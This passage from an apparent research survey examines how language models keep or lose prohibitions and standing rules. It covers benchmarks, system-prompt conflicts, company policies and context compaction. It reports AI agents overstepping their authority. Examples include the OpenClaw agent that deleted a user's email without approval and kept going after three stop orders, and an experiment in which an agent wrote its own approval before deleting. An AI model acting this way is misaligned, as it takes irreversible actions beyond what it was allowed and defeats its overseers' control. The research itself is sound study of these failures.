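A description was valid if it avoided all the forbidden words and did not give away the answer. Without a ban, the models used at least one of these words in about two-thirds of descriptions, so the bans went against a strong tendency. Naming the words still greatly reduced their use in every case. The main difference from Rana's task is that a Taboo player can reword a description, whereas Rana's model had to answer in a single word.

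The share of valid descriptions rose from 72.2% to 97.4% with reasoning. Reasoning may not account for the whole increase, because Candussio and colleagues applied a repetition penalty only in the reasoning runs. Such a penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, so if it covered the prompt, it would have directly reduced the model's use of the listed words.

The models followed the rules about as well as people did. Human players gave descriptions free of forbidden words 82.1% of the time when they spoke without preparation and 97.5% when they wrote carefully. But the models' descriptions were much less useful, since people guessed the answer from 23% of those written under the instruction, compared with 85% to 95% of those by human players. A benchmark that checks only for banned words would not detect this difference.

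Candussio and colleagues also tried enforcing the ban with software that blocks forbidden words as the model writes. This removed almost all violations, and people guessed 38% of the resulting descriptions. The crudest version blocked far too much. When one card banned the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", the software blocked all 2,171 tokens that resembled "per" or "la", the ordinary words for "for" and "the". A later version checked each word only after the model had completed it, which left ordinary prepositions available unless they broke the rule.

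In another condition, the researchers identified internal features of Gemma 3 4B that matched the banned words and pushed the model's state away from those features, without naming the words in the instruction. Only 55.7% of the descriptions were valid, and among those that people tried to guess, nearly half switched to another language. In this game, at least, a plain instruction that named the words worked much better than trying to suppress them inside the model.

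### Rules that go against habits

Programming rules, like prohibitions, can conflict with a model's habits. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026), several models wrote programs under six rules per task. Tang marked two rules in each task in advance as likely to go against the model's usual approach. Over 247 runs, compliance was 99.8% for the ordinary rules and 90.5% for the marked ones.

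Most of the failures concerned the styling of web pages. Models often write styling directly into the code for a page component, which is called inline styling. They broke a ban on it in 19 of 21 runs of one task. Another task required CSS Modules, which keep styling in separate files, and models failed to use them in 17 of 21 runs. Some of those failures were unavoidable because the task also asked for everything in a single file. But the results give no sign that the ban was harder to follow than the requirement, and both went against the models' habit of writing styling inline.

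Tang then tested eight more bans on a Claude Opus model, with nine programs for each ban. The model always followed seven, including bans on Python's standard tools for logging and for handling file paths. It broke the eighth, on a toolkit called urllib, in every program. It avoided urllib when connecting to a website, as intended, but used a urllib function to split up web addresses. The ban may have failed because it covered a whole family of functions, some of which seem barely related to the rule's purpose.

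Abbreviating the rules made no measurable difference. In Tang's test, models complied with 97.2% of the rules when they were written as terse tags and 97.0% when they were written as full sentences. The tags kept the distinction between "use" and "do not use" clear, unlike some of the convoluted sentences in Zhan and colleagues' test.

ChatGPT's consistent failure to avoid em dashes when told to fits the same pattern, since it used them habitually. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid them if users asked it to in their custom instructions, a setting that applies to every conversation. Digital Trends warned that the same request in an ordinary message might still fail.

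### Prohibitions in long conversations

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) makes the strongest claim that prohibitions are weaker than requirements. It calls prohibitions "omission constraints" and requirements "commission constraints". Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models, each of which played an assistant investigating a fault in a web application. Early in the conversation, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

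In the headline result, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of responses at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. At all three turns, every response included the required incident number and the opening "STATUS:", and at least 93% included the required closing tag.

Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four of the 12 models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, had only two violations in 363 trials. The table shows how compliance changed between turn 5 and turn 25 in the other three. Each figure is based on 30 trials.

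| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headings marked with # | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
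| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Only compliance with the ban on bullet points fell by more than a few points in all three models. The models followed most other bans but often failed the closing-tag requirement. Gamage reports that prohibitions failed significantly more often than requirements in all three models. In the published rates averaged over all six conversation lengths, however, prohibitions failed more often only in Mistral, which broke 18% of prohibitions and 1% of requirements. Nemotron broke 9% of prohibitions and 16% of requirements, and Qwen broke 15% of prohibitions and 21% of requirements.

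Gamage labelled the incident number and the bullet ban as equally hard, to show that difficulty does not explain the gap between them. But these labels are Gamage's own judgement. Including a fixed string is among the easiest constraints in other tests, and the ban on the first person, which Gamage also labelled hard, almost never failed. The final request also encourages bullet points much more than it encourages "however" or "I", because it asks for a full timeline that covers which service failed, how the switch to a backup worked and which components were affected.

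Another possible explanation is that models copy their own earlier replies. Each reply that starts with "STATUS:" or uses bullet points gives the model an example to repeat. Gamage acknowledges that an early slip could lead to later ones, and suggests testing this by replacing the earlier replies with perfect ones.

Gamage favors the explanation that a growing context draws attention away from the rules, and tested this by adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions to some trials. Mistral then obeyed the bullet ban less often at turn 5 (50% instead of 73%), but more often at turn 16 (43% instead of 33%) and equally often at turn 25. If added length simply reduced compliance, it would have done so at all three turns. In two other models, padding of similar length but different content reduced compliance much less than the tool descriptions did, which also suggests that length is not the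 whole cause.

The design limits what the results mean for safety rules. Gamage describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, but they were not in the system prompt. The model read them at turn 2 in a file that the user told it to open, and a model may give such a file less weight than a system prompt. The rules were also about formatting, as stand-ins for safety rules such as a ban on revealing passwords. Gamage argues that both kinds work alike but did not test this, and training may have strengthened a ban on revealing passwords but not one on bullet points. Tests of operational safety rules are better evidence on that question.

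Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions before compliance falls below 50%, which happened after about 11 turns for Mistral and 7 for Qwen. The abstract states that this restores compliance, but the paper reports no test of it. The intervals are also unreliable, because Qwen's figure applies only to runs without extra tool descriptions. With them, Qwen broke the bullet ban in 90% of responses at turn 5, so a reminder every seven turns would have come too late. An operator would also want to act long before half of the responses break a rule. Reminders are still a sensible precaution that takes little effort, since repeating requirements helped in the earlier experiments on placement.

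### When a prohibition is fragile

The evidence doesn't support treating prohibitions as a generally weak kind of constraint. In Vasileva's benchmark, models obeyed a ban on a single word about 90% of the time, more often than they included a list of required words. A prohibition becomes fragile when it blocks what the model would most naturally write, especially if the task leaves no good alternative. It becomes more so when the model can break it at any point in a long response, or when earlier replies have already broken it. Requirements that go against a habit can fail just as badly. (These findings concern text, and negation in prompts for image generators is a separate problem.)

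The ban on refund dates in the kettle email should be fairly safe by this standard, because an apology and a request for a photo do not call for a date. A model would be more likely to break the ban if the customer had asked when the money would arrive, because the natural reply would then include a date, just as the natural answer to Rana's question is "Paris".

In that case, the shop owner could tell the model what to write instead, for example that the shop will confirm the date separately. Rana also recommends wording instructions positively and banning a whole category instead of a named word, but has not tested either. A program that looks for dates in the finished email would catch many of the remaining failures, but would miss phrases such as "before the weekend".

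## Tests of standing rules in system prompts and long conversations

If a shop's system prompt forbids giving refund dates, the model could break the rule in two ways. It could give a date when a customer asks for one, or it could promise one without being asked, for example in its thirtieth reply. The two failures probably need different remedies, so it helps to test them separately.

Many standing rules protect people, for example by keeping records confidential or by requiring approval before a payment. Operators need to know whether models drop these safety rules more often than rules about tone or layout.

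### Trained behaviour and rules given as text

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, whether or not the prompt contains a rule against them. But the shop's ban exists only as text in the context, so it works only if the model has learned a general habit of obeying system prompts. The model has a stronger trained tendency to answer a customer's question about dates, because developers train models extensively to give users what they ask for. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) points out that the standard method of training on human preferences has no mechanism to stop helpfulness from overriding safety constraints when the two conflict.

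A model receives a system prompt as more text in its context, with a different marker at the start, so the prompt has no special force of its own either. In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave open models the same text first as a system prompt and then as a user's message, and the share of attention it received hardly changed. They conclude that a model's ability to follow system prompts depends more on its training data. That seems likely, although the amount of attention a text receives doesn't show whether the model complies with it.

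Models may already be trained to follow some of the safety rules found in system prompts, such as a ban on revealing passwords, for which Gamage substituted formatting rules. When a model follows such a rule, the wording in the prompt may have little to do with it. Models usually have no such training on an operator's own policies, such as which refunds need a manager's approval.

### Rules that compete with a user's request

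*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented IFEval tasks with formatting rules in three ways: with the rules and the request in one message, with the rules moved to the system prompt, and with the rules in the system prompt while the user asked for an incompatible format. In the third case, the models were supposed to follow the system prompt. The table shows how well four of the 13 models followed the original rules in single exchanges.

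| Model | One message | Rules in system prompt | User asks for a conflicting format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3% | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9% | 68.4% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama followed the rules about equally well until a user contradicted them. GPT-4o then did better, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's work on training models to rank system prompts above user messages. The results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because the models differ in many other ways. The strict scoring also penalized responses that asked the user for clarification or tried to satisfy both the rules and the user, even though an operator might have been content with them.

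SysBench found a much smaller effect. Annotators rewrote 500 system prompts from real usage logs and gave each one five user messages, about a fifth of which conflicted with the system prompt. GPT-4o met all the relevant constraints in 77.8% of replies to compatible messages and 71.4% of replies to conflicting ones. GPT-4 Turbo did equally well on both, and GPT-3.5 did better on the conflicting ones. Different grading criteria partly explain these results. Replies to compatible messages had to satisfy both the user and the system prompt, but replies to conflicting messages only had to respect the system prompt, so a refusal could pass.

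Those models are old, and recent ones can keep following a clear rule under a lot of pressure. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), agents had to verify a request before making a change, and users without valid verification tried to persuade them to make the change anyway. Both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral 14B never gave in over 960 such conversations each. They also acted on at least 98% of verified requests, so they weren't simply refusing everything. The small Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed to have authority, but simple persistence didn't work on any model.

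That rule was unusually easy to check, since a request either had valid verification or did not. Models break vaguer constraints more easily. *Models Recall What They Violate* scored two models after each turn of a conversation in which the user pressed them to develop an idea further. Gemini Flash-Lite broke the original brief while still restating it correctly in 42.1% of runs after the first turn, 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth. GPT-5.4 never did so in more than 21.1% of runs. With neutral prompts, neither model's adherence dropped suddenly. If the models were losing track of the brief as the conversation grew, adherence should have declined gradually under both kinds of prompt, so the user's pressure is the better explanation.

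### Rules that lapse over fifty turns

The largest test of lapses is *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers extracted constraints from a collection of a million real chats and kept 1,446 that suit many tasks, that models don't satisfy by default and that different LLM judges assess consistently. Examples include "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky". They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a user with a particular job and interests asks questions over a day. A reply counted as correct only if it satisfied every constraint in force at that turn.

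The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| How the user gave the constraints | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% overstates the harm from adding constraints over time. Those conversations began with one constraint and ended with three, so accuracy would have fallen even if the model had followed each constraint as reliably as before. It is fairer to compare results only from the point when the third constraint arrives. From then on, models still did worse than in conversations that had all three constraints from the start, even though they had received two of the three more recently. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble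 retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with new ones. Models may also copy their own earlier replies, which did not follow the constraints that came later. SysBench offers some support for this, since replacing a model's earlier replies with correct ones improved its later replies, mainly in conversations where each message built on the last.

When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. A long conversation therefore doesn't in itself stop a model from following a rule. Accuracy fell over the turns after the user stated a rule, and it often fell faster after a replacement than at the start.

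Some of the decline may have occurred because the models could no longer see the rules. When a conversation outgrew a model's context, the software kept only the most recent part, which could remove a constraint from the first turn. Canaverde and colleagues report that some conversations exceeded the context. Truncation can't explain the fall in the random condition, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns. The judge also rejected 11.5% of compliant answers in a check, which lowers the scores, especially for replies that had to satisfy three constraints. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all the models were open, some with as few as 4 billion parameters.

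### Shorter conversations and newer models

SysBench's stability measure can be a misleading guide to whether compliance declines over a conversation, because it is cumulative. In conversations with connected messages, GPT-4o's first reply met every constraint 84.8% of the time, but all five replies did so only 33.7% of the time. A model with a constant failure rate would show a similar drop. A better check is how often the next reply met every constraint when all earlier replies had. For GPT-4o, that rate stayed between 78% and 82% from the second turn to the fifth. Conversations with no earlier failures may have been easier than average, which could hide some decline, but the published figures show little sign of one.

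In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven newer models with one standing rule per conversation. Average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. COMPLEXIF similarly found no decline over four to ten user messages. Success varied far more between models than between turns. DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time. Gemini's score was already 64% at turn 3, so conversation length doesn't explain most of its failures.

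In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule when the researchers asked about it in a separate copy of the conversation. The researchers also ran a smaller test, without Gemini, of conversations up to 50 turns long. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each figure is based on 72 responses, so the drop from turn 12 to turn 50 amounts to three responses. At turn 50, models recalled every numerical rule but followed only 79.2% of them, and all five failures involved counting something in the response. Models also miscount in single exchanges, so these failures may be miscounts rather than dropped rules. The study doesn't establish which kinds of rule last longest, because its text and tables give different figures. For instance, average compliance with rules about playing a role is 89.7% in one place and 95.2% in another.

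Small models seem to drop rules quickly. In *StateWise* (2026), where the user changed and withdrew constraints during the conversation, Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7% of active constraints at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Telling the model to write out the current constraints before each answer made compliance worse, because its lists were almost always wrong. It left out rules, invented others and never recorded that the user had withdrawn one. A reminder needs to come from something that keeps an accurate list, such as the operator's software.

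### Company policies

Companies give their assistants rules that are very different from constraints such as "be snarky". In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic rules with a benchmark called COPAL. They created 30 fictional companies with about 29 rules each, put the rules in system prompts and sent nine models 900 customer requests. Every request involved at least two rules. For example, a customer might ask for a product description, which one rule allows, and personal medical advice, which another forbids. A correct reply would describe the product and leave out the advice.

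The table shows how often models handled the requests correctly, by the kind of rule involved.

| What the rules required | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only the permitted part | 87% | 86% | 79% | 54% | 72% |
| Share some details and withhold others | 87% | 80% | 74% | 49% | 66% |
| Hand the customer over to the right service | 78% | 83% | 69% | 47% | 66% |
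| Meet a condition before answering | 82% | 74% | 64% | 50% | 59% |

Seven of the nine models had the most trouble with rules that set a condition, such as checking something with the customer first. When a request was designed to tempt a model into answering before it had met the condition, the model did so or made some other error 55.2% of the time.

Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of requests that involved only one of these same rules, but on 16% to 49% of requests that combined several. Longer requests were no more likely to fail than shorter ones, so length doesn't explain the gap. Testing rules separately overstates how well models follow them in combination, as it did with Harada and colleagues' writing constraints.

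COPAL's error rates are much higher than an operator should expect with ordinary customers, because the researchers designed the requests to expose mistakes. When they left out some of the design steps, the error rate for two models fell from 31.9% to between 4% and 11%. An error could also mean that the model withheld something it should have provided. Still, in a sample of 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and the chatbots got these wrong about three times as often as the rest.

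Many of COPAL's customers wanted something that a rule forbade, but the customers in *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had no reason to object to the rules, and agents still dropped them. The benchmark covers regulated services such as banking and insurance, where an agent must give certain notices, obtain consent and take steps in the right order. For example, a bank that wants written confirmation of a disputed payment must tell the customer so and provide an address. Seven models achieved the customer's goal in 69.3% of 840 runs, but did so while following every process rule in only 13.8%. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. Such a failure is silent because the bank still files the dispute correctly and the customer never learns that a notice was missing.

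The 13.8% counts only runs that met every constraint, so one minor miss was enough to fail a run. In 329 of the 466 cases where the agent met the goal but failed on process, only an LLM judge flagged the failure. The judge agreed with an expert on 88% of 120 runs, though the researchers had used those runs to develop it. Even allowing generously for judging errors, agents were far better at reaching the goal than at following the procedure.

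Agents doing such work seem to fail mostly by omission. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, includes tasks with forbidden actions or protected records. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 runs on these tasks, and most of their failures came from missing required parts. As with any prohibition, some of that compliance may be accidental.

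Consent rules are an exception, because an agent that skips the request for consent often goes on to do the forbidden thing. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handled long tasks on behalf of patients and sometimes booked care or released records without the patient's permission. Agents opened the guide on consent in 76% of runs, but often broke the rules even after reading it. In runs where the agent achieved all its goals, the first breach came a median of 42% of the way through, and in 35% of these runs it came in the first third. If agents were mainly losing track of the rule as the task went on, more of the first breaches should have come late. In seven of the hardest scenarios, almost every agent missed the same single permission, which suggests that they did not recognise that the rule applied.

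### Whether safety rules are lost more readily

Models break some safety rules far more often than others. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) measured four kinds of violation in eight models working on simulated economic tasks. GPT-5.4 violated privacy constraints 33.0% of the time but numerical limits only 3.5% of the time. For GLM-5, the rates were 41.7% and 2.7%. Violation rates for rules against discrimination ranged from zero for GLM-5 to 57.0% for the small Qwen2.5 7B. The paper suggests that privacy is hard because the model has to judge what is appropriate in context, whereas a numerical limit is clear. If so, how much judgement a rule requires may affect compliance more than whether it concerns safety.

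AuthorizationBench, from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a direct comparison. It measures how often agents do more than the user authorised. In one example, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some of them. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Part of the benchmark uses paired tasks that differ in whether the unauthorised action would cause direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones.

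Agents were not more likely to exceed their authority when safety was at stake, but the prospect of harm did little to restrain them. The result applies only loosely to system prompts because the limits came from the user's own request and were often implied. For example, a request for suggestions implies that the agent should not act on them.

None of these studies compares safety rules with equally difficult non-safety rules in the same system prompts, so there is no good evidence that models lose safety rules more or less readily than others. A fair test would pair rules that the model follows equally often when each is given alone, and that it would break equally often if the prompt left them out. The shop could pair a ban on giving out a customer's address with a ban on naming its courier. If some customers asked for the address or the courier's name and others asked for neither, the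 test would show separately how often the model breaks each rule when asked for the information and how often it does so unprompted.

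## Agents that lose a rule when their history is summarised

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her approval. OpenClaw is an open-source program that can read a user's mail, manage a calendar and run commands on a computer. Yue had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she had added "don't action until I tell you to".

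In a screenshot that Yue posted, the agent runs a series of commands to delete mail, one labelled "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It kept going until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes.

Accounts of the damage differ. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Kate Crawford, a researcher who raised the case at a trade fair in Barcelona, said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), records only an attempt to delete emails and is based on a single news report. In *A Meta AI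 security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, TechCrunch said it could not verify what had happened.

### What is known about the cause

Yue blamed compaction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent then "lost my original instruction". Her explanation is plausible. As Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* pointed out, the rule was only in the chat, and the contents of a large inbox would have filled the context. But none of these accounts includes OpenClaw's summary, so outsiders can't check whether it omitted the rule.

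Other instructions may also have contributed. When someone suggested that the agent's standing instructions had told it to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted every such line she could find. "Maybe I missed something", she added, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". TechCrunch suggested that the agent might have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox.

A lost rule could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent three orders to stop while the deletions were under way. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop", according to Tom's Hardware, but each of her messages contained other words. The screenshot doesn't show whether her messages reached the model before it issued its next command.

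The agent later admitted breaking the instruction and promised not to do so again. It also saved the instruction to its memory file, which survives compaction. The admission is poor evidence about the cause, because a model can explain a mistake fluently even when the explanation is false.

### From a long history to a short summary

Compaction typically works in four steps:

1. The software counts the tokens in the agent's history and compares the total with a threshold, such as 80% of the maximum context.
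2. Once the history passes the threshold, the software gives it to a model, often the one that runs the agent, and asks for a summary.
3. The software removes the history from the context and puts the summary in its place.
4. The agent continues from the summary and whatever message comes next.

Compaction rewrites the text itself, unlike methods that compress a model's numerical memory of the text. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average reduction of 182 to 1 for histories of about 100,000 tokens, which leaves roughly 550 tokens for everything the agent needs to know.

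The content of those tokens depends partly on how the summary is requested. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for a summary that will let the model continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." A rule such as "wait for my approval" describes how to do the task, so it fits none of these categories, and a summary can list every email reviewed and every email left to review without mentioning it. The rule may also be a single sentence near the start of a history that is almost entirely about other things.

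But the wording of the request can't be the whole explanation. OpenClaw uses a different prompt, called Pi, which has a heading where the summariser is told to list any constraints and preferences the user mentioned. If Yue's agent used this prompt, the summariser was explicitly instructed to record her rule.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues set up a similar situation to test whether compaction could cause such deletions. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked for suggestions about what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the software used the Pi prompt to compact the history once it passed 100,000. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, using one of five phrasings, such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a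 deletion.

| Condition | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

In one session, the summary changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. The agent was then told to continue, and it deleted ten emails.

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped it (37%). Losing the rule made deletion much more likely, but most of the agents that lost it deleted no emails.

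The researchers made only 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each one five times, so there were fewer independent runs than the table suggests. The rule survived in only 5 of the 20 summaries. Zero deletions in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of about 10%. Before compaction, the agent was also at a different stage of the task, still working through the first part of the inbox. The comparison between the last two rows is better controlled, because both conditions started from the same summaries and mailboxes. Restating the rule in the first message after compaction prevented more than half of the failures.

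It did not prevent them all. In one of the 13 remaining sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. A summary that describes the task as deletion may make the model less likely to follow a rule that forbids it, even when the model can read both.

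### How many rules survive

To measure losses more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing rules, such as "Reply in bullet points only" and a ban on opening files in a confidential folder. They inserted each rule into the first user message of 50 long histories. These were chats, sessions with software tools, and research sessions in which an agent worked on a single question. GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule was still present after compaction. In a check of 50 cases, its judgments all matched those of a human annotator.

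| Method of compaction | Tool sessions | Research sessions | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
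| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 17% is the average retention over the whole table, but it describes none of these methods well. GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, although its histories were more than twice as long, and everything else averages 6%. The last two methods don't write a summary, and keeping only the last five turns is bound to lose a rule from the first message of a long history. The table doesn't include the largest and newest models, and GPT-5.4-mini's results suggest that some of them may do much better.

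The chats are also an extreme case. Each one joins about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as expired, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session". The open models' research sessions were not joined in this way, and those models still lost most of the rules.

Another problem with adding a rule to a finished history is that the agent's later work shows no sign of it. Wang and colleagues therefore also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes, along with the sessions in which agents carried out those requests. No method retained more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping the last five turns retained 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked.

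Losing these natural constraints had a smaller effect on behaviour. When given two options for what to do next, the model chose the compliant one 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when the researchers added the constraint back. Many of the constraints probably required something the model would have done anyway. The researchers could not measure this directly, since the agents had done all their work with the constraints in context.

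The inserted rules had a larger effect. One test used six of them and let the model write its own reply or use its tools freely, as an agent would. The model complied in 27.8% of cases when the history had never contained the rule and in 73.4% when it had the full history with the rule. After the history was summarised, compliance was 31.8%, so almost all of the rule's effect disappeared. Adding the rule after the summary raised compliance to 99.7%.

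The 73.4% is also well short of 99.7%, so the model sometimes failed to apply a rule that was still in its context but far back. Two smaller models barely applied such rules in the two-option test. Qwen3 30B chose the compliant option 44.5% of the time without the rule and 45.7% with the rule at the top of the full history. Compaction raised its score to 59.8%, probably because a rule that survives is much easier to find in a short summary.

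### Position, wording, repetition and type

In the tool sessions, retention of rules reached about 90% when the history had 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the history grew. The summaries stayed almost the same length. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token history, so each sentence of the longer history was far less likely to be included.

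Later rules were also more likely to survive. In the tool sessions, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt retained 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. The researchers suggest this is because later rules are closer to the request for a summary, which comes directly after the history. In support of this, halving the history raised retention by 23 points for rules at the top and by 1 point for those at the bottom. Position had a much larger effect here than in the recent tests of rules within a prompt. People usually state their conditions at the start of a job, where a summary is most likely to lose them.

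Emphasis helped somewhat. The figures below are for gpt-oss-120b in the tool sessions.

| Wording | Anthropic prompt | Pi prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 9.1% | 24.4% |
| With "For the rest of this session" | 18.5% | 36.3% |
| With "This is an important constraint" | 22.0% | 38.3% |
| With both | 24.1% | 37.1% |

Repeating a rule in different messages raised retention quickly up to about ten repetitions, and the benefit levelled off at around 30, but few users would repeat a rule that many times.

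Agents lost rules of every type. Preferences, such as using metric units, tended to survive most often, with 36% surviving for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt across the three kinds of history. Rules about process, such as searching the web before answering, generally survived least often, though rules about actions, such as waiting for approval, did as badly or worse in several of the comparisons. But each type contained only three rules, so one unusually easy or hard rule could change the order.

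### Company rules and safety norms

An agent that loses a rule may still behave as the rule requires. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested when losing a rule leads an agent to break it. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, did some unrelated work, and then got a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. For example, the rule might forbid email to outside addresses, and the user would later ask the agent to send a document to an external lawyer. A program checked the agent's final tool call. Chen ran each task three times on each of seven models, for a total of 189 runs per condition.

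No model broke a rule while it was fully visible. After their history was summarised once, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs overall. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6 27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1. When the models were never given a rule, they did what it prohibited in 47% of runs, so summarising removed nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

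DeepSeek broke rules in 16 of 27 runs (59%) after compaction, and in 10 of 27 (37%) when it had never been given them. Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference is too small to support that.

Five of the nine rules were company policies with no obvious moral content, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 points on average. The other four rules forbade things that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs. Violations of these rose by only 6 points, apparently because training led the models to avoid such actions even when the text of the rule was gone. These figures measure behaviour, so they don't show whether summaries drop the text of safety rules any less often. They suggest that operators should worry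 most about rules that a model could not guess, such as a rule to wait for one person's approval before deleting newsletters.

Chen's best evidence on the cause comes from editing a summary. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it could read the full 5,900-token history. It broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so length alone cannot explain the difference.

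Chen then had three models write summaries for one another, using the company policies.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record therefore came largely from its summaries. As an agent, it broke the rule in about half of the runs when another model had written the summary. The agent matters too, although Chen attributes the violations to the summariser and not the agent. With the summariser held constant, the rates in the first row range from 33% to 93%, though each cell contains only 15 runs.

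The violation rate also depends on how much the software shortens the history. When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few real systems would set a limit as low as 15 words, but real agents may summarise their history many times. In a separate test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of summarising.

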